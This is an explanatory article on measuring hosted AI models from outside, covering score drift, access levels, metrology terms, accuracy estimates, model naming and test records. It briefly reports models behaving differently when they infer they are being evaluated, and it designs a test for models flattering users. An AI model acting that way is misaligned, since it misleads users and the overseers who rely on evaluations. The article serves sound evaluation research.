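# Measuring AI behaviour when the model is hidden and its platform changes

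## Why an AI system is hard to measure from outside

Black-box evaluation tests an AI system through its inputs and outputs alone. The evaluator sends text to the system and scores the replies, without access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or its internal activity. Most outside evaluators work this way because they have no alternative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the leading systems as often limited to queries, and as dependent on the developer's discretion. The system also runs on someone else's computers, and its owner can change it without notice.

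Suppose that in March an evaluator sends 100 questions to a model under a given name and marks 81 of the answers correct. In June the same evaluator sends the same questions to the same name, and 74 answers are correct. The figures are invented, but the situation is an ordinary one, and at least six things could account for the drop:

1. The model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same afternoon would also have differed.
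2. The provider's servers introduced small numerical differences, which can tip a close choice between two words even with the deliberate randomness turned off.
3. The provider retrained or replaced the model, and the weights behind the name in June are not those of March.
4. The weights stayed the same, but the provider rewrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), or a router, the software that assigns each request to one of several models, began to send some questions elsewhere.
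5. The system had stored something from earlier sessions, perhaps from the March test itself, and drew on it.
6. The scorer changed. A human marker grew stricter, or the provider of a model judge (a language model that marks the answers) updated it.

We cannot tell from the two scores alone which of these causes produced the gap. Random sampling could do it. A model that always answers 63 of the questions correctly, always fails 7, and gets each of the other 30 right half of the time has an expected score of 78. The standard deviation of one run is √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), about 2.7 points, and that of the difference between two independent runs is about 3.9. Roughly 9 per cent of such pairs would differ by seven points or more, in either direction, even though nothing had changed. A model that answers every question identically each time could also score 81 and then 74 if the provider added a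 line to the system prompt that led it to decline seven questions it used to get right. The same scores would result if the judge stopped accepting seven loosely worded answers.

The evaluator cannot tell from the difference between the March and June scores how much each of the six possible causes contributed. Equal scores would not have ruled out a change either, since the effects of a better model and a stricter scorer can cancel out. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as several runs on one day to measure the randomness, or the saved March answers marked again by the June scorer.

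### How a request becomes an answer

An evaluator normally uses a program to send requests to a model through an endpoint, which consists of a network address and a model name. The requests are short. In Microsoft's sample code for GPT-5, an OpenAI model, the caller supplies the model name, an instruction to be helpful, the user's question, a limit on the reply's length and a level of "reasoning effort", and the provider supplies everything else.

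Before the model receives a question, the provider's software looks up which model the requested name currently refers to. This may be a snapshot (a dated version that the provider says it keeps fixed) or the latest release. A router may choose between a fast model and a slower one. The software may then add its own system prompt, notes from stored memory and descriptions of available tools, and a filter may block the request. If the request goes through, the model receives one long text, and the evaluator's question can be a small part of it.

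The model handles this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each possible next token *i* it computes a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. If the only possible tokens at *T* = 1 are "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, their log probabilities (natural logarithms) are about −0.51 and −0.92. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to about 0.69, and raising it to 2 lowers the probability to about 0.55. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always takes the most probable token. After each choice, the software appends the token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error on the server can therefore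 change which one is chosen, and that difference can affect the rest of the answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide or summarise it. If the model has tools, it can request a web search or a calculation. The platform runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues generating from there. The same search can return pages in June that did not exist in March. An output filter may also replace the answer with a refusal, which the evaluator cannot reliably tell from one written by the model.

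The settings an evaluator can control vary from model to model. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings can differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenAI lets callers choose among seven levels of reasoning effort, but temperature and log probabilities are less reliably available. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one user reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a temperature but not a request for log probabilities, and another that gpt-5-nano accepted only a temperature of 1. A second thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, though one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. These user reports may not hold for later models, but they show that a test plan that relies on temperature zero may be impossible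 to carry out on the next model.

| Part of the system | Can an outside evaluator see it? | Can an outside evaluator set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and the evaluator's own instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Model name | Yes, though not always what stands behind it | By choosing from the provider's list, sometimes a dated snapshot |
| Provider's system prompt | Usually not | No |
| Routing | Rarely | Sometimes, by naming a specific model |
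| Temperature | Only the value sent | On some models |
| Reasoning effort | Only the value sent | On models that offer it |
| Log probabilities | On some endpoints | No; the evaluator can only request them |
| Stored memory | In part, if the product displays it | Often by switching it off or opening a new account |
| Tools | The evaluator's own fully, the provider's in part | Partly |
| Weights, hardware and serving software | No | No |
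| Scorer | Yes, except for the inside of a hosted model judge | Yes, with the same exception |

When a caller leaves an option unset, the provider chooses its value. OpenAI, for instance, reports in its changelog that its interface for agents now condenses long conversations in the background by default, a process called compaction. The provider may therefore handle the same request differently than before.

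### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out the usual scale of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the software samples its output, or some activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network). White-box access opens the full system, including its weights and activations, and lets the evaluator train the model further. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers documentation, source code, training data and deployment details.

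Papers disagree about what counts as grey-box access, the level between black-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes control over sampling settings as grey-box access and a view of the model's raw reasoning as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reverses this, treating the reasoning text as grey-box and temperature, a sampling setting, as something black-box access should preferably include. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box to mean access to the logs, system prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it deploys another firm's model.

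It matters which of these is available when explaining the March and June scores. Log probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer, so they help estimate the effect of random sampling. Logs and system prompts would reveal a rewritten instruction or a rerouted request, which log probabilities alone cannot establish. It seems best to use "grey-box" only for access to some internal figures, such as log probabilities, and to name logs and prompts separately. Charnock and colleagues do roughly this, treating the system prompt and the inference settings as information about the model rather than as access to it. They also say a provider might withhold log probabilities because an analyst can use them to work out details of the model's architecture.

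Researchers disagree about how useful black-box access is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and that its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that the evaluator sees only how the system responds to inputs someone thought to try, and cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Both positions can be right, because estimating a rate on specified questions is easier than finding a rare failure or its source. But "guaranteed" is too strong, because a test run in March is faithful to the system as the provider served it to that account at the time, and the system may have changed by June.

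Deeper access would not remove every difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, used "white-box" for evaluation that derives a program's performance by inspecting its code, and observed that this becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex. Someone with all the weights of a large language model must still run it to find out how it answers, so the same randomness affects their results. They also could not detect a changed system prompt from the weights alone. For comparisons over time, evaluators may benefit more from what Charnock and colleagues call stable access, meaning continued use of the same model after newer versions replace it. Charnock and colleagues also note that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days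 as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Repeatability, reproducibility, reliability and validity

Metrology, the science of measurement, has settled terms for the kinds of agreement an evaluator might look for. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *measurement repeatability* as measurement precision, the closeness of agreement among repeated results, under *repeatability conditions*. These include using the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location to measure the same or similar objects repeatedly over a short period. For a language model, this might mean running the same questions ten times within an hour, with the same settings, script and scorer.

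JCGM defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision under reproducibility conditions, which include different locations, operators and measuring systems. A note adds that a specification should state, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not. These definitions come from the third edition. A draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between April and July 2026 and keeps entries for both terms.

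The March and June tests don't fit either definition well, because three months is not a short period and the evaluator deliberately changed nothing. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* describes an intermediate category used in metrology, in which the procedure and location stay the same over a long time but other conditions may change. A harder problem is that all these definitions apply only to measurements of "the same or similar objects". If the provider replaced the model in April, the seven points are a real difference between two objects and don't measure the precision of the test. The evaluator doesn't know whether the system stayed the same, so they cannot classify the disagreement.

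Belz (2022), in *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP*, put the definitions into a form that suits language technology. A measurement *M*ᵢ takes a measurand *m* (the quantity it is meant to determine), an object *O*, a time *t*ᵢ and a set of conditions *C*, and returns a value *v*ᵢ:

repeatability: precision of *v*₁ … *v*ₙ, where *M*ᵢ: (*m*, *O*, *t*ᵢ, *C*) → *v*ᵢ

reproducibility: precision of *v*₁ … *v*ₙ, where *M*ᵢ: (*m*, *O*, *t*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ) → *v*ᵢ

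The only difference is the subscript on *C*. A test of reproducibility must vary at least one condition, and the evaluator has to know and state which. On this account, repeatability and reproducibility are properties of measurements, so it makes little sense to call a model "reproducible" without naming the quantity measured and the conditions.

Belz's worked example shows how much the conditions of a test can affect a score, even when the code is available. Several teams re-ran an essay-scoring program. One version originally scored 0.428 on weighted F1, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1. Another researcher got 0.574 using the same code and division of the test data in a different computing environment. The eight scores for that version ranged from 0.426 to 0.600, and their standard deviation, corrected for the small sample, was 14.63 per cent of their mean. For a different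 version of the program, the figure was 4.5 per cent. An evaluator who works through an endpoint cannot see the computing environment.

Measurements can agree closely and still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are reliable because they are consistent, but they are always wrong. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement procedure's results, while validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation of a score. Readings from a thermometer that fluctuates at random are neither reliable nor valid, so the chapter treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

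Test theory also defines reliability more narrowly, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems being tested. The two senses can differ. If every model answers all 100 questions correctly on every run, the results repeat perfectly but can't be used to tell the models apart.

A faulty thermometer can still measure a change in temperature if its error stays the same. If such a thermometer reads 22 degrees in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, the room has warmed by three degrees. Similarly, an imperfect judge can accurately measure the difference between two versions of a model only if its error is the same for both. If the judge gives long answers higher scores and the June model writes longer ones, the June model's scores will rise for reasons unrelated to correctness. Repeating the test won't reveal this error, because it recurs each time.

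A score can also be consistent yet fail to represent ordinary use. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) notes that models may behave differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them, and that their training data may already include the classic tests. Either effect could recur in every run, which would keep the scores consistent.

### Hidden states, changing platforms and approximate patterns

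A hidden state is anything inside the system that affects its output but that the evaluator cannot observe, such as internal activity, stored memory or an undisclosed instruction. The system may therefore be in different states when it receives two identical requests. *AI Behavioral Science* adds that one model can have several behavioural profiles, and cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained a model on one narrow task and found that its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned. If a test elicits only one profile, its results don't describe the others, and the evaluator may not know how to elicit them.

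The platform, meaning everything around the weights that affects the output, changes on the provider's schedule. The provider can also update or retire a model between tests, so *AI Behavioral Science* treats findings about proprietary models as observations of a changing system on a particular date. Human populations change too, but more slowly and more visibly to researchers. An evaluator who keeps no exact record of a test cannot go back to it months later.

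Even when the platform does not change, a model's behaviour repeats only approximately. Each answer is a single draw from a distribution, which shifts with the wording, order and language of the question. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore asks researchers to report the number of draws, the temperature, the spread of responses and how much the result varies across paraphrases. The claim "the model refuses such requests" is too vague to confirm or refute, but a second evaluator could check a claim that it refuses between 70 and 80 per cent of a stated set of requests, in English, without tools, during the first week of June.

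## Defining what is measured and recording which system was tested

To check a claim that a model refuses 70 to 80 per cent of certain requests, an evaluator has to know what "the model" refers to. It could mean the weights, the endpoint that served them in the first week of June, or the whole public product, including its system prompt, filters and tools. Belz's notation uses a separate symbol, *O*, for the object being measured. The choice of object determines which conclusions a score supports and which changes count as errors.

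### Weights, endpoint or product

Suppose the provider in the earlier example installed a new filter in May that blocks seven questions the model would have answered correctly. Leaving randomness aside, the score falls from 81 to 74. The new score is correct for an evaluator measuring the endpoint, which did get worse at these questions, but wrong for one measuring the weights, which are as good as before. Someone who wanted to know about the provider's chat product learns little from either score, because that product may have had a different filter all along.

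A result about fixed weights lasts longest, because anyone with a copy of the file can repeat the test years later. The evaluator still needs to state the prompt, temperature and software, because these also affect the output. To draw conclusions about the weights from an endpoint, an evaluator without the file has to trust that the provider hasn't changed them and argue that nothing else in the system affected the score.

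Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, a preprint on language models used as judges, argue that a result identified only by a model name covers only the visible behaviour of the endpoint tested during the period of observation. If researchers tested the endpoint in the first week of June, they would need to test it again or assume that nothing relevant had changed before applying the result to July.

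Buyers and regulators will often care most about the product, since that is what people use, but product results are also the hardest to transfer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for a model released in September 2026, lists five levels of reasoning effort and ten tools, including web search, a code interpreter and a hosted command line. A test at one level of effort and without tools gives little information about an assistant that searches the web before it answers. A test of the whole assistant may show that it gave bad advice in 12 per cent of conversations, but not whether the weights, the search results or a filter were responsible.

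### A fixed set of questions or the population behind it

The evaluator must also decide which questions the result is about. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered AI 800-3, separate two quantities that evaluators often report under the single name "accuracy". *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. *Generalised accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the test. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the system answers question *i* correctly under the stated conditions, and the test has *n* questions, then in simple notation

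benchmark accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ

generalised accuracy = E[*p*ᵢ], with question *i* drawn at random from the population

The average score on the test can serve as an estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. Take the imaginary model from the first section, with 63 questions always right, 7 always wrong and 30 right half of the time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 78 per cent, and the 2.7 points calculated there are the standard error of a single run. For generalised accuracy, the evaluator must also allow for the luck of having drawn these 100 questions and not another 100. With *k* runs of each question, the standard error is then

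√[(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*]

where *B* is the variance of *p*ᵢ between questions (here about 0.097) and *W* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question (here 0.075). One run gives a standard error of 4.1 points. Ten runs of each question reduce the error for benchmark accuracy to 0.9 points but the error for generalised accuracy only to 3.2. Even with unlimited runs it would stay at 3.1, because repeating the same 100 questions provides no information about other questions.

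Many evaluators calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, says this method is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues applied both definitions of accuracy to 22 models on three well-known benchmarks. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, which need more assumptions but can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy.

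Which quantity to use depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether an endpoint changed between March and June can send the same 100 questions both times and needs only benchmark accuracy. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions that nobody has written yet needs generalised accuracy, and must specify the population of questions more precisely than "similar questions". On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST reports that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a population with more chemistry would produce lower scores. Describing the population by difficulty would not help much, because the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the models found the questions.

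The formula also assumes that the questions are roughly a random sample. If the test's designers kept only the questions that last year's models failed, widening the interval does not correct the result, because the interval is still centred on the wrong value.

### From a vague claim to a repeatable pattern

Complaints such as "the model flatters users" are common but too vague to be shown false. To turn this one into a claim about a repeatable pattern, an evaluator has to specify the conditions, which kind of response counts as flattery, a scoring rule, a rate, a tolerance and a period.

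The conditions should include a comparison. A model that praises every essay is too generous, but it flatters the user only if it praises an essay more because the user wrote it. The evaluator could collect 200 short essays that teachers have judged weak and submit each one twice, once with the user claiming to have written it and once with the user saying that a stranger did. Everything else should stay the same, so each submission starts a new conversation in English, without tools, and ends with the question "What do you think of it?"

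The response class might be "a favourable overall verdict", meaning the reply calls the essay good or recommends handing it in without major changes. A class that is too broad, such as "contains a compliment", would include a critical review that opens politely. The class should also be as detailed as the claim requires and no more, so an evaluator who only needs the winner of a ranking should count winners. Zhu and Zhang compared two sets of 100 replies to identical requests, in which a judge ranked ten candidates. The complete ranking matched in 78 cases, while the top candidate matched in 95.

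The scoring rule turns replies into members of the class, and it can change what the test measures. Zhu and Zhang found this out by accident. They showed a language model part of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and had it answer A or B, where one letter meant that the solution would end in a correct answer and the other that it would not. From the log probabilities of the two letters, ℓ₊ for the "correct" letter and ℓ₋ for the other, they calculated the probability of "correct":

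*r* = exp(ℓ₊) / [exp(ℓ₊) + exp(ℓ₋)]

They then repeated some of the measurements with the meanings of A and B swapped. The median change in *r* was only about 0.02, but the order in which the model ranked the four solutions to a problem tended to reverse. The median rank correlation was −0.63, on a scale where 1 is the same order and −1 the opposite one. The model's preference for a letter was mixed up with its judgement of the solution. To separate them, Zhu and Zhang converted each probability to log odds, *z* = ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)], and took half the sum and half the difference of the two versions:

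*z*(sym) = (*z*⁺ + *z*⁻)/2  *b* = (*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)/2

Without any letter preference, *b* would be zero apart from noise. Its median was 0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones, so subtracting a constant would not have removed the bias. Zhu and Zhang describe these figures, which come from 136 pairs of measurements on one model, as exploratory. Averaging the two versions cancels the simplest form of the bias, but they warn that more complicated interactions between letters and content may remain. An evaluator who had used only one assignment of letters would have unknowingly measured "judged correct when A means correct".

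In the essay test, a script could change "your essay" to "the essay" in each reply so that two people can mark it without knowing which version produced it. A third person would settle disagreements. The marking rule should also cover refusals and truncated replies, which count as not favourable here.

The rate in this case is a difference between two percentages. Suppose a pilot suggests that it is about 20 points. The evaluator then chooses a tolerance, say 5 points either way, according to how large a difference would matter to someone relying on the result. A tolerance narrower than the disagreement between identical tests would make the pattern impossible to confirm. The finished claim might read:

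> From 1 to 5 June, the endpoint gives a favourable verdict on these 200 weak essays 20 percentage points more often, with a tolerance of 5 points either way, when the user claims to have written the essay than when the user says a stranger did. In each case, the user submits one essay in a new English conversation without tools and asks for an opinion.

This claim is clumsier and much narrower than "the model flatters users", but another evaluator could test it and find it wrong. It applies only to the 200 essays. Extending it to weak essays in general would need a sampling argument like the one for generalised accuracy. A claim about flattery in general would need evidence from other situations, such as users asking about their business plans or political opinions.

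### Scales and invariance

Some researchers want a more general theory of what may be measured in AI systems and how. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, an extended abstract, outlines one that would combine metrology, psychometrics, the mathematical theory of measure and the representational theory of measurement. The last of these treats measurement as a mapping from relations between things to relations between numbers. Write *A* ≽ *B* for "system *A* is at least as capable as system *B* on task set *T*". A function φ represents this relation if

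*A* ≽ *B* exactly when φ(*A*) ≥ φ(*B*)

Such a function can exist only if the relation is an ordering. If judges prefer model *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, no three numbers can represent their preferences. The same problem arises when someone wants a single figure for "capability" but *A* is better at programming and *B* is better at translation. Perrier accepts that one scale for all tasks may not exist and that evaluators may need partial or multidimensional orderings instead.

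How much the numbers mean depends on which transformations would leave the claim intact. Perrier applies the standard classification of scales to AI:

| Scale | Permissible transformation | Perrier's example | What an evaluator may compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Type of architecture | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Position on a leaderboard | Order |
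| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | A hypothetical capability score from a test-theory model | Order and differences |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Training time, energy use | Order, differences and ratios |

Evaluators often assume more about a scale than they have justified. Suppose a model judge rates replies from 1 to 5, giving model *A* 3 and 3 and model *B* 1 and 4. *A* has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the ratings only express an order, the evaluator could equally well replace the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and *B* would then have the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Percentages can cause a similar problem. Suppose one model rises from 50 to 60 per cent correct and another from 80 to 90. The gains are equal as counts of questions, but in log odds, which many test-theory models use for ability, they are about 0.41 and 0.81. The evaluator can report that both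 models gained ten questions in a hundred but needs a further argument to conclude that they improved equally.

Zhu and Zhang constructed 85 sets of ten arithmetic solutions, each with one correct solution and nine containing errors of known size, and had a model judge rank every set four times. This produced 3,060 comparisons between a correct and an incorrect solution. The judge ranked the correct one higher in 79 per cent of comparisons when the relative error was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, in 81 per cent for errors of 1 to 10 per cent, and in 99 per cent for errors of 10 to 100 per cent. This rise came mostly from the mix of error types in each size range. Within four of the five types, larger errors were not easier to detect, and for the largest off-by-one errors the judge preferred the correct solution in only a third of 36 comparisons, which is worse than guessing. On this evidence,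 from one judge in one session, the rankings can separate right from wrong better than chance overall but can't be used to measure how wrong a solution is.

Perrier also uses invariance more broadly, to mean whether an attribute can still be found when the context, training data or user population changes. In the essay test, the evaluator would have to check that "favourable verdict" means the same to markers reading Spanish replies as to those reading English ones before comparing flattery in the two languages. Perrier draws a related distinction between an instrument's indication, such as a raw score, and a measurement outcome, such as an ability inferred from that score through a statistical model. The 20 points in the essay test are an indication, and the evaluator would need a model connecting essays with other situations to reach an outcome such as a "tendency to flatter".

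Perrier proposes, in outline, that evaluators state for every claim the objects compared, the numbers used, the mapping between them and the transformations allowed. Few evaluators could currently do this for "alignment" or "reasoning". It is much easier to do for the rate of a defined response in a defined set of requests, because the evaluator only has to decide whether each reply fits the definition and count those that do. This is a good reason to start with such rates, even when the evaluator eventually wants to study something broader.

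### How well a name identifies the system

Once the evaluator has defined the quantity, someone else must be able to find out which system produced the result. Zhu and Zhang propose that evaluators report one of three levels of identification alongside settings such as temperature:

| Level | What identifies the system | What the evaluator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name only | The endpoint's visible behaviour in one period |
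| L1 | A snapshot or deployment identifier that the provider keeps fixed | The same weights throughout; behaviour may still vary |
| L2 | A hash of self-hosted weights, with the software version, the class of hardware and settings that limit numerical variation | Much closer agreement between repeated runs on a quiet server, which the evaluator must verify |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. A later evaluator can use it to confirm that two files of weights are the same. At L1 the evaluator has no file to check and relies on the provider's statement. Even L2 does not guarantee identical answers, as Zhu and Zhang found when they tested one self-hosted model.

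The levels describe how firmly the evaluator has identified the weights and the software that runs them, not how useful a test is. A self-hosted copy at L2 lacks the provider's router and filters, so it may be a poor guide to an L0 endpoint that serves the same weights. No level covers a complete product, so evaluators need to record its memory, tools and system prompt separately.

### What providers promise about model names

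Whether a test is at L0 or L1 depends on the provider's naming rules, which are easy to misread. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, models before the 4.6 generation have a snapshot date in their full names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot. Names from the 4.6 generation onward have no date, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. So although the two short names differ by only one digit, a test under claude-sonnet-4-5 is at L0 and one under claude-sonnet-4-6 is at L1.

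In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* stated that aliases usually moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. An evaluator who started a two-week test on an alias just before a release could have sent half the questions to one model and half to another.

Anthropic commits not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. But it says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour, so "configuration" evidently doesn't cover everything that affects the output. Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable ID's behaviour changes unexpectedly. An outside evaluator cannot confirm this and should also consider random variation, which can cause differences without any update.

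The evaluator should also record whether the test used a global or a regional endpoint, because identical weights can run on different servers. In October 2025 Anthropic described snapshots with the same date as identical across all platforms, but Amazon's and Google's cloud services offered its models through both global endpoints, which route requests dynamically, and regional ones.

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version of a model so that its performance and behaviour stay consistent. This is a broader promise than Anthropic's, which covers only weights. On 24 October 2026, the only snapshot OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Astra was gpt-6-astra, the undated model name. An evaluator can cite the page and claim L1 on OpenAI's word, but could not tell from the name alone if OpenAI later treated it as an alias for a dated version. When Zhu and Zhang requested an older model, GPT-4.1,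 by its undated name, every response gave the dated name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. This is a good reason to save the name returned with each reply.

Some of OpenAI's model names are meant to refer to different models over time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Models* described Chat Latest as the latest Instant model used in ChatGPT, and Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red as aliases for models used in cybersecurity work. A product name can also stay the same when the model changes. OpenAI announced on 28 May 2026 that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, the interface for developers. Even the word "snapshot" is not always a reliable sign that a name refers to a fixed model. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models due for withdrawal, classes gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest as "model snapshots" despite the "latest" in their names. OpenAI told developers on 8 May 2026 that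 it would shut both down on 10 August, so an evaluator who had used either had about three months to repeat the test.

These rules differ by provider and model generation, and providers rewrite their documentation, so the evaluator should save a dated copy of the relevant page with the results.

### Fingerprints and settings

Some endpoints return a *system fingerprint* with each reply, a string that identifies the configuration used to produce the reply. If fingerprints worked perfectly, an evaluator could detect a server change by watching for a new value. Zhu and Zhang tested this by repeatedly sending the same 100 requests to models from four providers over two days. Each request asked for a ranking of ten solutions, and two replies counted as agreeing only if all ten positions matched.

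Mistral's and Qwen's endpoints returned no fingerprint. OpenAI's returned 19 different values during one day's requests. Pairs of replies with the same value agreed in 85.4 per cent of cases and pairs with different values in 88.4 per cent, so a matching fingerprint did not predict a matching answer. DeepSeek's endpoint returned one constant value, which included a build, a date and the numerical precision of the weights. An evaluator would hope for this kind of identifier, yet agreement among replies with that value was only 0.879.

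The figure of 0.879 comes from ranking ten solutions of similar quality, so it is not a general rate of agreement for DeepSeek's model. Swapping two neighbouring solutions counts as a complete disagreement, and a yes-or-no question might well have produced more consistent replies. The result does show that the output can change often while the fingerprint stays constant. Zhu and Zhang attribute the variation to the way servers group and process requests, which is below the level of the deployment. Elsewhere in the preprint they are more cautious, saying they showed that heavy load could produce variation of this size on one self-hosted system, but not that it was the cause on the providers' servers.

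A missing fingerprint doesn't show that the system is stable either. In the earlier comparison, where 22 of 100 rankings changed, the model name, the reason each reply ended and the empty fingerprint field were the same on both days, so an automatic check of the metadata would not have detected a change. Evaluators should still save the fingerprint, even when it is empty, because a new value may help to date a change noticed by other means.

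Endpoints do not always handle settings as documented, so the settings an evaluator sends are also weaker evidence of what was tested than they appear. Before the test of four providers, Zhu and Zhang made 270 calls to check how the endpoints handled settings, and found four contradictions with the documentation. Two settings documented as ignored caused the endpoint to reject the request. One was the *seed*, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. A documented limit on reply length had no effect, and a model in its default reasoning mode exceeded it 39 times over. A field that the provider claimed to fill came back empty. Separately, one provider refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6.

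An evaluator can find most such problems with a few trial requests. For example, they can test a length limit by asking for a long reply and seeing where it stops. The record should then state whether the endpoint accepted each important setting with a visible effect, accepted it without one, or rejected it.

### A completed test record

Zhu and Zhang wrote a log entry before and after every request. They saved the exact text sent, the unmodified reply and hashes of both. They also recorded the times in UTC, the model name returned, the fingerprint, the number of tokens, the reason the reply ended, the status code, the number of retries and the response headers, except for anything in the headers resembling a password.

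Zhu and Zhang's own mistakes show why an evaluator needs this much detail. In one run they received 100 replies to 100 requests and could use none of them. The setting that should have turned off the model's reasoning mode never reached the provider, so every reply ran into the length limit. The setting was present in their program, so an evaluator has to save the request as sent to catch this kind of fault. In 19 early runs, the saved results referred to configuration files in another folder, and someone later changed those files. Zhu and Zhang could no longer establish exactly what they had run, so they treated the conclusions as exploratory.

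They also supply a checklist of 24 items for evaluators to report, and recommend that evaluators write "unmeasured" for any item they cannot answer. The following record applies these ideas to the essay test. The provider, the model and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Percentage of favourable verdicts when the user claims authorship, minus the percentage when the user names a stranger |
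| Object | The endpoint from 1 to 5 June 2026; not the weights alone and not the chat product |
| Questions | A fixed set of 200 weak English essays, each in two versions, with five runs of each version; file and hash saved |
| Claim under test | 20 points, with a tolerance of 5 either way, written down on 29 May |
| Route | Provider's own interface, global endpoint |
| Name requested | model-x-2026-04-15 |
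| Name returned | model-x-2026-04-15 in 2,000 of 2,000 replies |
| Identity level | L1, on the provider's word; copy of its naming policy saved on 1 June |
| Fingerprint | Two values, one on 1,214 replies and the other on 786 |
| Temperature | Endpoint rejected 0 in a trial; test used 1 |
| Reasoning effort | "Low"; endpoint accepted it, and replies in a trial used fewer tokens than at "high" |
| Length limit | 800 tokens; effective in a trial |
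| Seed | Endpoint accepted it, without a visible effect |
| Provider's system prompt and filters | Unknown |
| Memory and tools | New conversation for each request; no tools offered; no stored memory according to the documentation |
| Requests | 2,000 planned and 2,003 sent; three timed out and the script repeated them |
| Incomplete replies | Nine reached the length limit; scored as not favourable under the rule set in advance |
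| Scoring | Two human markers, unaware of the version; they disagreed on 140 replies, which a third marker settled |
| Excluded data | A pilot of 40 requests on 27 May, in which the effort setting did not reach the provider; files kept |
| Result | 412 of 1,000 favourable against 208 of 1,000, a difference of 20.4 points |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of at most 2.0 points for these 200 essays, if replies are independent; not calculated for other essays |
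| Disagreement between identical tests on different days | Unmeasured |

Suppose a second evaluator repeats the test in December and finds a difference of 9 points. With this record, she can have the December markers rescore the June replies, compare the requests byte by byte and check whether the endpoint still returns the same model name. If the June replies get the same scores and the requests and model name match, she still cannot rule out a change on the provider's side or ordinary day-to-day variation, which the June evaluator did not measure.

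## Measuring how much identical tests disagree

The record of the June essay test is missing one measurement, which is how much the results of two identical tests on different days would differ. Without this figure, called the noise floor, nobody can tell whether a fall from 20 points in June to 9 in December is unusual. Part of the noise comes from deliberately random sampling. An evaluator can switch this off on some endpoints by setting the temperature to zero, but replies to identical requests often differ even then.

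### Why replies differ at temperature zero

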